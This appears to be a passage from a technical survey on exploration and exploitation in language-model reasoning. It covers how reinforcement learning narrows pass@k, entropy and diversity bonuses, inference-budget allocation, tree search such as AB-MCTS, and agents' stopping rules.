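The usual training method is a *policy gradient*. Each attempt has an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem that needs A, four using A and four using B, and two of the A attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The advantages of the A attempts add up to 1 and those of the B attempts to −1, so A becomes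 more likely. Problems that need B have the opposite effect, but there are only a quarter as many of them.

If z = ln(π_A/π_B) measures the preference for A, the average update from one problem is proportional to

π_A π_B (θ_A − θ_B).

This is 0.125 for a problem that needs A, −0.125 for one that needs B, and 0.075 on average over all 100. The factor π_A π_B also explains why a very rare approach gets no reinforcement. If the model uses B once in a million attempts, a group of eight will almost never include it. The advantages of the eight A attempts then add up to zero, and z does not change, even if B would have solved the problem every time.

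*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) studies an idealized version in which training multiplies each approach's probability by e^(τf), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here f is the approach's success rate over all the training problems and τ is the amount of training. In the example, f is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, so at τ = 10 the model uses A 95% of the time. The table gives *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

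| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 68% | 76% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |

The entropy of the model's choice falls from 0.69 to 0.19, which lowers the effective number of approaches from 2 to 1.2. Researchers call a drop in entropy to near zero *entropy collapse*. They usually measure entropy over tokens, which can be misleading. Liu constructs a case in which the entropy of approaches falls from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy of tokens rises from 6.85 to 7.27, because the model spreads its probability over more wordings of fewer approaches.

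Liu proves that if each approach is the only way to solve at least one problem, any update that raises pass@1 makes the model worse at some problem. Liu concludes from this that reinforcement learning cannot add reasoning ability without a loss elsewhere. But the proof keeps each approach's success rate fixed, so it assumes that training doesn't make the model better at using any approach.

The other assumption, that problems share approaches, has experimental support. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero, so training on that problem doesn't change the model. If problems were independent, a model's answers to unsolved problems would therefore stay as varied as before. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. On unsolved training problems, the models produced fewer distinct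 answers in the same number of attempts than they had before training, because the narrowing had spread from the solved problems.

### One answer against hundreds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their *base models*, the versions from before reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model gave one answer per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each gave tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 answers per problem.

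Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. They used GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
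| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers also read the reasoning for the 25 hardest problems that one base model solved on a test of school mathematics. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success.

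Lower token entropy accounts for only part of the loss, since raising the temperature until the trained model's token entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly. *Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, raised success at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably. They think a model rarely samples outside the habits it learned before that training, and that its unusual attempts mostly fail and earn no reward.

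### Replies and retests

Two replies argue that narrowing occurs but is not the general rule. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training favours exploitation, while longer training encourages exploration and can widen a model's range. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains at 128 attempts only when the model saw little of the task in its original training and the problems are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Standard mathematics and programming do not meet the first condition.

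*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) questions these measurements. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so one curve may dip below another because of a few unlucky problems. Yang therefore required statistical evidence of both a gain at small k and a loss at larger k. Of nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one narrowly met this standard, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests.

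The limit on answer length also distorts the comparison, because base models more often reach it before finishing. With DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yang found no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At the 8,000-token limit, 31% of the base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's.

Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 answers to each and the 32,000-token limit. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

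| Trained model | Lead at 1 answer | Lead at 128 answers | Clear crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

ProRL had unusually long training, so its loss counts against the idea that longer training reliably widens a model's range. The missing crossings are weaker evidence than they appear. In Yang's simulations, one of the earlier tests had only a 21% chance of detecting its estimated loss, even with 256,000 answers per model. Yang also trained four versions of one small model with GRPO and drew up to 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 answers per problem and stayed behind. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

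Yang found that ProRL's base model solved two AIME problems at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Hard problems became easier on average, but the loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time, often one that the base model already tended to give. The trained model still failed on most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to continue from.

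The effect is real but smaller than it appeared in the first curves, and it varies between models. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none included the leading models of 2026.

### Entropy terms in the training objective

The traditional remedy for entropy collapse is an *entropy regularizer*, which adds a reward for uncertainty at every token. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, instead adjust the advantage of each token:

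A_new = A + bonus,

where the bonus grows with the model's uncertainty at that token but never exceeds half the size of A. Right answers therefore gain more, and wrong ones lose less, at the points where the model was undecided, such as "however" or "let's verify". The cap prevents the bonus from turning a penalty into a reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@16 |
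| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5.2% | 66.7% | 54.4% | 88.8% |
| GRPO | 11.9% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 65.4% |
| GRPO with entropy regularizer | 16.0% | 50.0% | 57.4% | 70.4% |
| GRPO with adjusted advantage | 12.6% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 74.0% |

The adjustment recovered half of the loss on AIME, where ten points is only three problems, and a little over a third on MATH500. There was no loss to recover with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, because ordinary GRPO beat the base model on all four tests at the largest number of answers.

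Token entropy was again a poor guide to the range of approaches a model tries. After 2,000 steps it was 0.34 with GRPO and 0.17 with the adjusted advantage, yet the adjusted model solved more problems when given many attempts and wrote longer answers that tried more cases. Both entropy figures depend on a setting that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Without it, entropy fell to 0.03.

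*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) changes the training goal by rewarding the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts. This kept entropy high during training, whereas rewarding single attempts let entropy fall. The method also gave better results than an entropy regularizer.

### Bonuses for rare answers

Song and colleagues reward variety in final answers instead of tokens. They treat each possible chain of thought as an arm of a bandit. With K chains and T trials, any algorithm's worst-case regret, the number of successes it loses, can reach about min(T, K), because only one chain may lead to the right answer. But many chains lead to the same answer, and the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average. If trying one chain taught the model about all the others with the same answer,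 regret would grow only like √(mT ln T), where m is the number of answers. For 50 answers and 10,000 trials, leaving out constants, that is about 2,100 lost successes instead of up to 10,000. When learning carries over only partly, the model also loses successes while searching for the right answer, and this loss grows as chains that lead to it become rarer.

In practice, the first version of the bonus was min(1, 1/√N), where N counts how often the model has given that answer to that problem. It helped on the training problems but not consistently on new ones. A checker that has rejected an answer once will always reject it, so Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus wasted effort on known mistakes. A second version subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. A third ignores history and penalizes answers that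 repeat within the same group of attempts. These are average scores on new problems at the end of training on the harder of two problem sets:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@32 | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@1 | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 39.9% | 58.0% | 19.6% | 36.2% |
| Bonus for rare answers | 39.2% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 38.8% |
| Bonus minus a constant | 41.9% | 58.9% | 24.2% | 39.3% |
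| Penalty for repeats | 41.2% | 59.4% | 22.7% | 41.0% |

The gains at 32 answers are within or close to the variation between repeated training runs. Llama also peaked at 47.4% earlier in training with ordinary GRPO, so stopping then would have preserved more of its range than any of the bonuses did.

### Exploration in training and exploration when solving

Song and colleagues distinguish two goals that these methods often mix. Exploration during training means trying many different answers over time, so that the right one has a chance to earn a reward. Exploration when solving means that the finished model's attempts at one problem differ from each other. In principle, either can occur without the other. A model could try a new answer in each round of training but repeat it eight times within that round, which explores over time without any variety within a round. It could also give the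 same eight different wrong answers in every round, so that its attempts vary but it never learns anything.

In the experiments, models trained with the bonus minus a constant solved more training problems and collected more distinct answers over time. The penalty for repeats gave more variety at any one moment, with 5.4 distinct answers in eight attempts at an unsolved problem, compared with 4.9 for the bonus and 4.8 for GRPO. The final model trained with the penalty also usually had the best success at 32 answers.

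The best evidence that training choices affect the variety of a model's later answers comes from experiments like these, which change only the training objective and keep the model and problems the same. Yue and colleagues made a similar comparison by raising the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32. The trained model's success rate over many sampled answers improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it. Using 32 attempts also required more computing, so the researchers trained that version for fewer steps, which may account for some of the difference.

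In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used a training objective that rewards a model for moving away from its previous version, while the usual penalty keeps it close to a fixed reference model. They tested whether this helps when a user draws ten answers and takes a majority vote. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, over ordinary training on four combinations of model and test.

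| Training method with the added term | Gain with one answer | Gain with a vote among ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Learning from pairs of right and wrong answers | 0.2 | 1.1 |

If extra variety caused the gain, the gain should be larger with voting, as it was for the method that learns from pairs. With GRPO, the gain was larger for single answers, so much of it probably came from better training rather than more varied attempts. The measurements of variety do not fit that explanation either. On the hardest problem set, the added term raised the variety of four-word sequences by 47% with GRPO but by only 5% with the method that learns from pairs, which benefited more from voting. This measure tracks wording, and none of these studies directly counts the approaches a model uses before and after training.

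### When narrowing helps

Training that removes bad approaches improves a model's results at any number of attempts. In Yang's tests, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B hit the length limit before finishing 78% of its answers, compared with 2% for a trained version. The trained model led by 26 percentage points when each model gave one answer and by 38 when each gave 128. In Liu's theory, narrowing to one approach does no harm if that approach is at least as good as every other on every problem. An approach that is only best on average, like approach A in the example of 100 problems, does not meet this condition.

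Narrowing the range of approaches also helps a user who can draw only one answer, or who cannot tell which of many answers is right. For the final model in Yue and colleagues' table, the success rate on new problems rose from 10% to 28% with one answer per problem, but fell by 5 points with 256. That loss matters only to someone who can check all 256 answers, and for that user the training has over-exploited.

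## Dividing a reasoning budget between new attempts, refinement and stopping

Training shapes how a model tends to approach a problem, but whoever runs the model decides how to use the available computation. The model can write many separate answers, keep improving one, or build an answer step by step while software compares the partial versions. Several models can also share the work.

| Method | What it explores | What it exploits | What picks the final answer |
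| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts with a vote | Whatever differs between fresh attempts | Nothing, because no attempt sees another | The most common answer |
| Independent attempts with a checker | The same | Nothing | A test that each answer passes or fails |
| Refinement of one attempt | Changes to the current answer | The current answer and any feedback on it | Usually the best score, or the last version |
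| Tree search over partial solutions | Alternative next steps | Steps that have led to good results | The best score among finished solutions |
| Several models | Ideas that one model might not have | The model that is doing best on this problem | A score or a vote |

### Voting and checking

Suppose a model's attempts reach the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest scattered among other answers. If a vote picks the most common answer, more attempts make it more likely to pick that wrong one. A perfect checker would instead find a right answer in 20 independent attempts 99.9% of the time.

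A strong checker therefore changes the best way to divide the budget. A vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most popular, so an approach the model rarely uses has almost no influence. With a checker, one correct answer is enough, so trying unlikely approaches can be worthwhile. The solver can also stop at the first success and use the remaining budget elsewhere.

The checker has to be very reliable when right answers are rare. If 2% of attempts are right and the checker accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones, only 29% of the accepted answers are right.

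Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied a budget shared among many problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, attempt number k + 1 is the first success with probability

p(1 − p)^k,

which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). A sixteenth attempt is therefore worth most on a problem that the model solves about 6% of the time, where it adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of success. If the model succeeds half the time, an earlier attempt has almost certainly worked already. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the sixteenth attempt adds only 0.1 points.

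At least 13 of the 221 papers in Bae's survey use rules that give the hardest problems the most attempts. This is nearly optimal when the model can solve most of the problems within the budget. On hard problem sets, the best published rule of this kind achieved at most 13% of the possible gain over splitting attempts equally, even when Bae supplied the true success rates.

A solver with a checker can drop each problem once it is solved and choose which one to try next. If nothing distinguishes the problems in advance, it does best by taking turns among the unsolved ones. When Bae added success rates from a related model's earlier runs on the same problems, Thompson sampling raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Two other bandit rules gained about as much, so the information mattered more than the choice of rule. Forecasts that were easier to obtain, such as a language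 model's guess at each problem's difficulty, added at most 1.7 percentage points. The gain nearly vanished when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

### Why a higher temperature may not produce new approaches

Independent attempts explore only to the extent that their approaches differ, and raising the temperature often changes only their wording. A higher temperature can also spoil an unusual approach, because it adds randomness both when the model chooses the approach and at every token while carrying it out.

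Suppose that at temperature 1, a model starts an unusual proof 1% of the time, and each of the proof's 200 tokens has a 0.5% chance of a fatal error. Once it starts, the model completes the proof without a fatal error 37% of the time. At temperature 1.2, it starts the proof 2.1% of the time but completes it only 9% of the time. The chance that an attempt produces the whole proof falls by about half, from 0.37% to 0.19%. Real losses may be smaller because many unlikely tokens are harmless synonyms.

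*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a tree search that avoids exploring reworded duplicates. One of its tasks is planning a delivery route one customer at a time. After the model proposes several next steps, software removes those that break a rule, such as a load limit. It then merges replies that choose the same step in different words, so that the search does not spend its budget on the same partial route twice. This works because a program can extract the chosen step from each reply, whereas deciding whether two mathematical proofs share an approach is much harder.

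### A bandit rule for going wider or deeper

Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS) combines fresh attempts with refinement. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, designed it for tasks where software can score a complete answer from 0 to 1, for example by the share of tests that a program passes. Each point in its tree is a complete answer, not a partial one. The search repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

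1. Start at the root, which holds only the problem.
2. Choose between writing a new answer here and moving to one of the existing answers below. Repeat the choice at each answer reached.
3. When the choice is a new answer, or the search reaches an answer with nothing below it, call the model. At the root it writes a fresh attempt. Anywhere else it refines the answer it has reached, using the feedback on that answer and the ones above it.
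4. Score the new answer and update the records along the path.

The choice in step 2 uses Thompson sampling. One version of AB-MCTS pools the existing answers into a single option, "continue", and compares it with "generate". In a simplified example, three fresh attempts scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three refinements scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. If the software treats each score as a fraction of a success and starts from a uniform prior, its distributions are Beta(2, 3) for generating and Beta(3, 2) for continuing. It draws a random value from each and picks the option with the higher one, so it still makes a fresh attempt 24% of the time. Standard tree search instead adds a fixed number of new answers each time it expands a point, five in this study, however good they are.

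Misaki and colleagues compared the methods with 128 model calls per problem. These are success rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles:

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts | 37.8% | 37.9% | 15.0% |
| Refinement of one attempt | 37.8% | 30.1% | 8.7% |
| Standard tree search | 36.7% | 37.5% | 9.0% |
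| AB-MCTS, separate estimate for each answer | 38.9% | 40.6% | 12.3% |
| AB-MCTS, pooled estimate | 38.7% | 40.4% | 14.0% |

AB-MCTS scored one to three points higher than independent attempts on the programming problems and one to three points lower on the puzzles. When the puzzles were run with another model, DeepSeek-V3, and a budget of 512 calls, independent attempts began to level off and AB-MCTS overtook them. Comparing methods by number of calls ignores that independent attempts can run at the same time and need no feedback between them.

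The adaptive rule may help mainly by avoiding a bad choice of method. In three machine-learning competitions, refinement was best in one and independent attempts tied for best in another, while AB-MCTS came first or second in all three. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) also finds that the best fixed way to divide the budget depends on the task, and proposes a UCB rule that spreads calls over many separate chains of refinement.

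A bandit rule can still explore too much when calls are few. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) argues that with tens or hundreds of calls, the UCT bonus for little-tried branches outweighs small differences in score. Its method, ExTS, widens the gaps between high scores. In one setting, scores of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.62 and 0.79. ExTS also normally refines an answer more than once only if its score is outside the lowest quarter.

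On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, with Claude Sonnet 4 and 128 calls, ExTS solved 19.1%, standard tree search 18.1% and the pooled version of AB-MCTS 17.1%. The whole test has 182 problems, so two points is fewer than four problems. These results are weak evidence for any ranking, and they do not repeat AB-MCTS's advantage over standard tree search.

### Several models in one search

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a version of AB-MCTS that also uses Thompson sampling to choose which model writes the next answer. The company tested it on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with up to 250 calls per puzzle. The models wrote programs to transform coloured grids, and each program's score was the share of worked examples it reproduced.

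Independent attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles, and AB-MCTS with the same model found one for 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the share to over 30%. In one search, o4-mini wrote a wrong program, and the other models used it as a hint to write a correct one. Combining models can therefore help when one model fails to propose a correct answer, though Ran and colleagues' doubtful gain from combining two models on molecules suggests that it doesn't always help.

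However, these figures count a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 programs was correct. A program can reproduce every worked example and still be wrong on the real question. When Sakana AI used a simple rule to pick two final answers per puzzle, the search with several models solved 19.2%, or 23 puzzles instead of more than 36. Better selection would therefore have added more solved puzzles than switching from independent attempts to the search with several models did.

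### The diversity profile

AB-MCTS learns during a search whether to go wider or deeper. Choraria and colleagues ask whether the model's habits can predict the answer. They call the probabilities π_i that a model uses each approach its *diversity profile*, and split what makes a problem hard into three parts:

- The problem itself may leave it unclear which approaches can work. If approach i can work with probability p_i, this part is the sum of the entropies of these yes-or-no questions, and no model can remove it.
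- The model may choose approaches badly. This part is Σ π_i* ln(π_i*/π_i), which compares its profile with that of an ideal model, π*. If the ideal model uses one of two approaches 80% of the time and the real one uses it 5% of the time, the mismatch is 1.91. At 60% it is only 0.09.
- The model may carry out a good approach badly. This part compares its success rate θ_i with the ideal one for each approach that can work.

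New attempts mainly address bad choices of approach, while refinement addresses bad execution. Nobody can observe the ideal model, so this distinction is more useful for thinking about failures than for measuring them.

Choraria and colleagues then derive when refinement beats independent attempts. A solver has N attempts, spends a share α on finding approaches and the rest on the best one, i*. If an average attempt succeeds with probability θ̄, let

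R = ln(1 − θ_i*) / ln(1 − θ̄).

Concentrating on i* does at least as well as N independent attempts if α ≤ 1 − 1/R. Finding i* with probability at least 1 − η requires

α ≥ ln(1/η) / (N ln(1/(1 − π_i*))).

The solver needs an α that meets both conditions. Suppose again that approaches A and B succeed 2% and 20% of the time, and that the model uses B in one attempt out of ten. Then θ̄ is 3.8% and R is 5.8, so α can be as high as 0.83. With 50 attempts, the solver needs 29 to be 95% sure of trying B, which leaves 21 for using it. This split succeeds about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for 50 independent attempts.

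The proof assumes that the solver recognizes the best approach once it appears, which is a strong assumption because most attempts with B also fail. If the solver spends the last 21 attempts on A by mistake, it succeeds only 35% of the time. In this example, it has to identify B correctly about 79% of the time for the plan to do as well as independent attempts. The formula also leaves out exploratory attempts that happen to succeed, which is appropriate when exploration uses little compute and stops before reaching an answer.

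A similar calculation applies to a model that changes its approach after a failed attempt. With the same success rates for A and B, switching helps if the model starts with A more than 45% of the time. Switching can therefore help even a model that picks B, the better approach, slightly more than half the time, because a failure is evidence that the attempt used A. Choraria and colleagues did not test this, because a word like "wait" may mark either a real change of approach or just rumination.

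### Testing the profile on eight models

In the main experiment, eight models tried 1,024 very hard mathematics problems. The baseline was 16 independent attempts. The alternative was to write 32 short openings, keep the six that differed most, and use the rest of the budget to refine them. To refine, the model either branched off at the tokens where it had been most uncertain, or criticized a wrong attempt and tried again. The table gives the share of problems solved.

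| Model | Independent attempts | Branching | Self-criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruction-trained | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B, RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction-trained | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B, RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
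| Nemotron-3 30B, instruction-trained | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Choraria and colleagues conclude that refinement helps models with little diversity and harms base models, which have more. They measured diversity directly by comparing up to 32 answers to each question, using an effective count like the one for approaches but based on text similarity. Base models gave more varied answers than instruction-trained ones in all three families. Their wrong answers were also more varied than their right ones, so some of this diversity was just varied mistakes.

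The evidence for the rule is mixed. OLMo's base model gained from refinement, contrary to the prediction. The largest gains also went to the models with the lowest baselines, which had the most room to improve. The Nemotron model with the largest gain often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. However, high baselines cannot explain the large losses of the other two base models, because the instruction-trained Qwen model had the same high baseline and lost nothing. Both refinement methods also used information about whether an attempt was wrong, so the gains could be smaller without a checker.

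The researchers found a similar difference when they used branching to collect attempts for reinforcement learning. The base version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model finished at 16% accuracy, compared with 27% after ordinary training, and the instruction-trained version finished at 59%, compared with 61%. They had not tuned branching for training.

### When to stop looking

An agent that searches for information must also decide when to answer. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (2026) makes this an explicit choice for its controller, which can start a line of reasoning, extend one, check what answer one would give, drop one, or stop and answer. Most agents have no separate rule for stopping and can run out of budget without answering.

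Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, studied this with an agent called SLEUTH, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. It answers questions that require linking facts from several documents and has 20 turns. On every turn it updates a list of confirmed facts, a ranking of possible answers and a list of open questions. Liu added a *commitment trigger*, a message that tells the agent to answer from what it has. The trigger comes after a set number of turns, provided that the agent has at least two confirmed facts. These are the results on 405 questions that each need four linked facts:

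| Trigger | Correct | Ran out of turns | Correct among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Turn 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Turn 16 | 51.4% | 14.8% | 59.7% |
| Never | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

Triggering too early made the agent answer before it had enough evidence, and never triggering left a quarter of the questions unanswered. Triggering at any turn from 10 to 14 worked about equally well. Liu chose the trigger point on the same benchmarks, so it may not suit other tasks.

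In 92% of the runs that ran out of turns, the correct answer was in the text the agent had collected. This figure overstates what stopping could achieve, because the agent still has to pick the right name from the many in a document. The message triggered at turn 14 led the agent to answer about another 14% of the questions, but it got only another 4% right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about three in ten of the extra ones. The same message raised the accuracy of an agent without organized notes only from 42.0% to 42.2%.

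### Recognizing useless results and searching anyway

An agent may keep searching because it misjudges its results, or because it fails to act on a correct judgment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these explanations by secretly breaking an agent's search tool. The agent had eight actions to answer a question, and the broken tool returned unrelated paragraphs. Sometimes the tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately was not always right. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, to avoid affecting the original run.

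Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. At that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions on its own, but when the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right using what it remembered from training.

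Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents stop in response to evidence by comparing agents at the same step. They held the step constant because an agent that stops based only on the number of steps taken would also stop more often after a long run of failures. One group had seen only useless results, and the other had seen a useful result earlier and then a useless one. An agent that responds to accumulating failure should stop more often after seeing only useless results. Without help, all four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, stopped less often in that case.

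Changing the prompt mostly affected when the agents stopped, but did not make that timing depend on the evidence. When Qwen3-8B was told that it could answer from memory, it often answered before the tool could recover. When the smaller models were told the budget, they waited until the last action to stop. Doubling the budget to 16 made them wait until the sixteenth action, and they succeeded no more often. The instruction "stop after five useless results" worked only partly, and smaller models that were shown a running count of useless results did not use it to decide when to stop.

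The researchers then made the software enforce that rule, so that after five useless results the agent could only answer. Averaged over all patterns of failure, success rose from 50% to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 51% to 57% for Qwen3-32B. Stating the budget helped Qwen3-32B just as much, raising success to 58%, but the model used 46% more tool calls when the budget doubled, with no gain. Only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly on the evidence without enforcement, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

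This resembles over-exploitation, because the same agent does better when it spends fewer actions on one source. But a greedy player stays with an option because its record looks good, while these agents kept using a tool after judging its results useless. More accurate estimates would not have helped them much, but a rule that made them act on their judgments did help.

The right rule depends on how sources fail. A limit of five suits the broken tools here because they recovered after at most three failures or not at all. When Zhang and colleagues tested tools that recovered later, the rule sometimes ended the attempts just before the tool started working again.

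## Other causes of poor results that resemble over-exploitation

The agents that kept calling a broken search tool looked stuck on one option, although they had already judged it useless. Other faults can also produce runs that stay with one idea and end with a poor answer while budget remains. Dividing the budget differently between exploration and exploitation would do little or nothing to fix many of these faults.

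### Proposal, execution and evaluation

To end up with a better answer, a system has to come up with a better approach, carry it out correctly, and identify the result as better. In a *proposal failure*, the system almost never comes up with the better approach. In an *execution failure*, it tries the approach but makes mistakes. In an *evaluation failure*, it produces the better answer but keeps a worse one. The invented figures below describe three systems that each make 20 attempts at a problem.

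| Main weakness | Attempts that use the better approach | Success rate of those attempts | Chance of picking a right answer once it has one | Overall success | Overall success if every attempt uses the better approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | 4.3% | 50% | 100% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| Execution | 50% | 4.3% | 100% | 35% | 58% |
| Evaluation | 50% | 20% | 40% | 35% | 40% |

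The first system is the easiest to mistake for one that over-exploits, because about 19 of its 20 attempts repeat other ideas. A system that over-exploits could have used the better approach more often without help. That was probably not true of DeepSeek on the molecular task or the weaker players in RE-SEARCH, which improved most when they got ideas from outside.

A system that tries a new approach once, executes it badly and goes back to the old one looks as if it settled early. Models that adopted the expert's approach to GPU programs often wrote a slow version of it. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for multi-step tool use, gives similar evidence. Accuracy fell as problems required more linked steps, even when the model had the right tools, and fell further when similar but wrong tools were also available.

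Noisy scores can cause evaluation failures. Suppose a new approach is truly one point better than a familiar one, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. In a single comparison, the new approach scores higher 76% of the time. But if the search has already produced twenty equally good versions of the familiar approach, at least one has probably been lucky, and the new approach gets the highest score only 22% of the time. Otherwise, the search keeps refining the familiar approach even though it has already tried the better one. Repeating the measurements would solve this, but trying more new approaches once each would not.

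### Losing track of the state

Some tasks require a long series of exact steps, and one mistake ruins everything after it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on puzzles that require rearranging a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order solves every such puzzle, so models have little need to look for a cleverer method. The difficulty is keeping track of the exact arrangement, or *state*, after each swap.

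The table gives accuracy on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps.

| Model | Unaided | Told the minimum number of swaps | Encouraged to reason at length | With an exact solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 29.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 93.1% |

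Across the twelve models, accuracy ranged from 17% to 42% unaided and from 76% to 94% with the solver. Guo and colleagues call the number of steps at which unaided accuracy falls to 50% the *deterministic horizon*, which was between 19 and 31 steps, depending on the model.

They fit the decline with an error rate that grows along the chain. For GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake is about 2% at the start and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, so the chance of m steps without an error is at most about

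exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)).

This gives an accuracy of 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, whereas a constant 2% error rate would give 55% for 30. These figures closely match GPT-4o's measured accuracy, but Guo and colleagues estimated them from the same data. They attribute the rising error rate to the model's attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier text, spreading more thinly as the chain grows. The spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise.

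Some of these failures look like bad search, since 21% of failed chains stopped too early and 11% went round in circles. Another 35% mixed up the state, and 27% misapplied a swap. But telling models to reason for longer added only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length added 0.9. Both changes should have helped more if the models had been stopping too soon out of habit.

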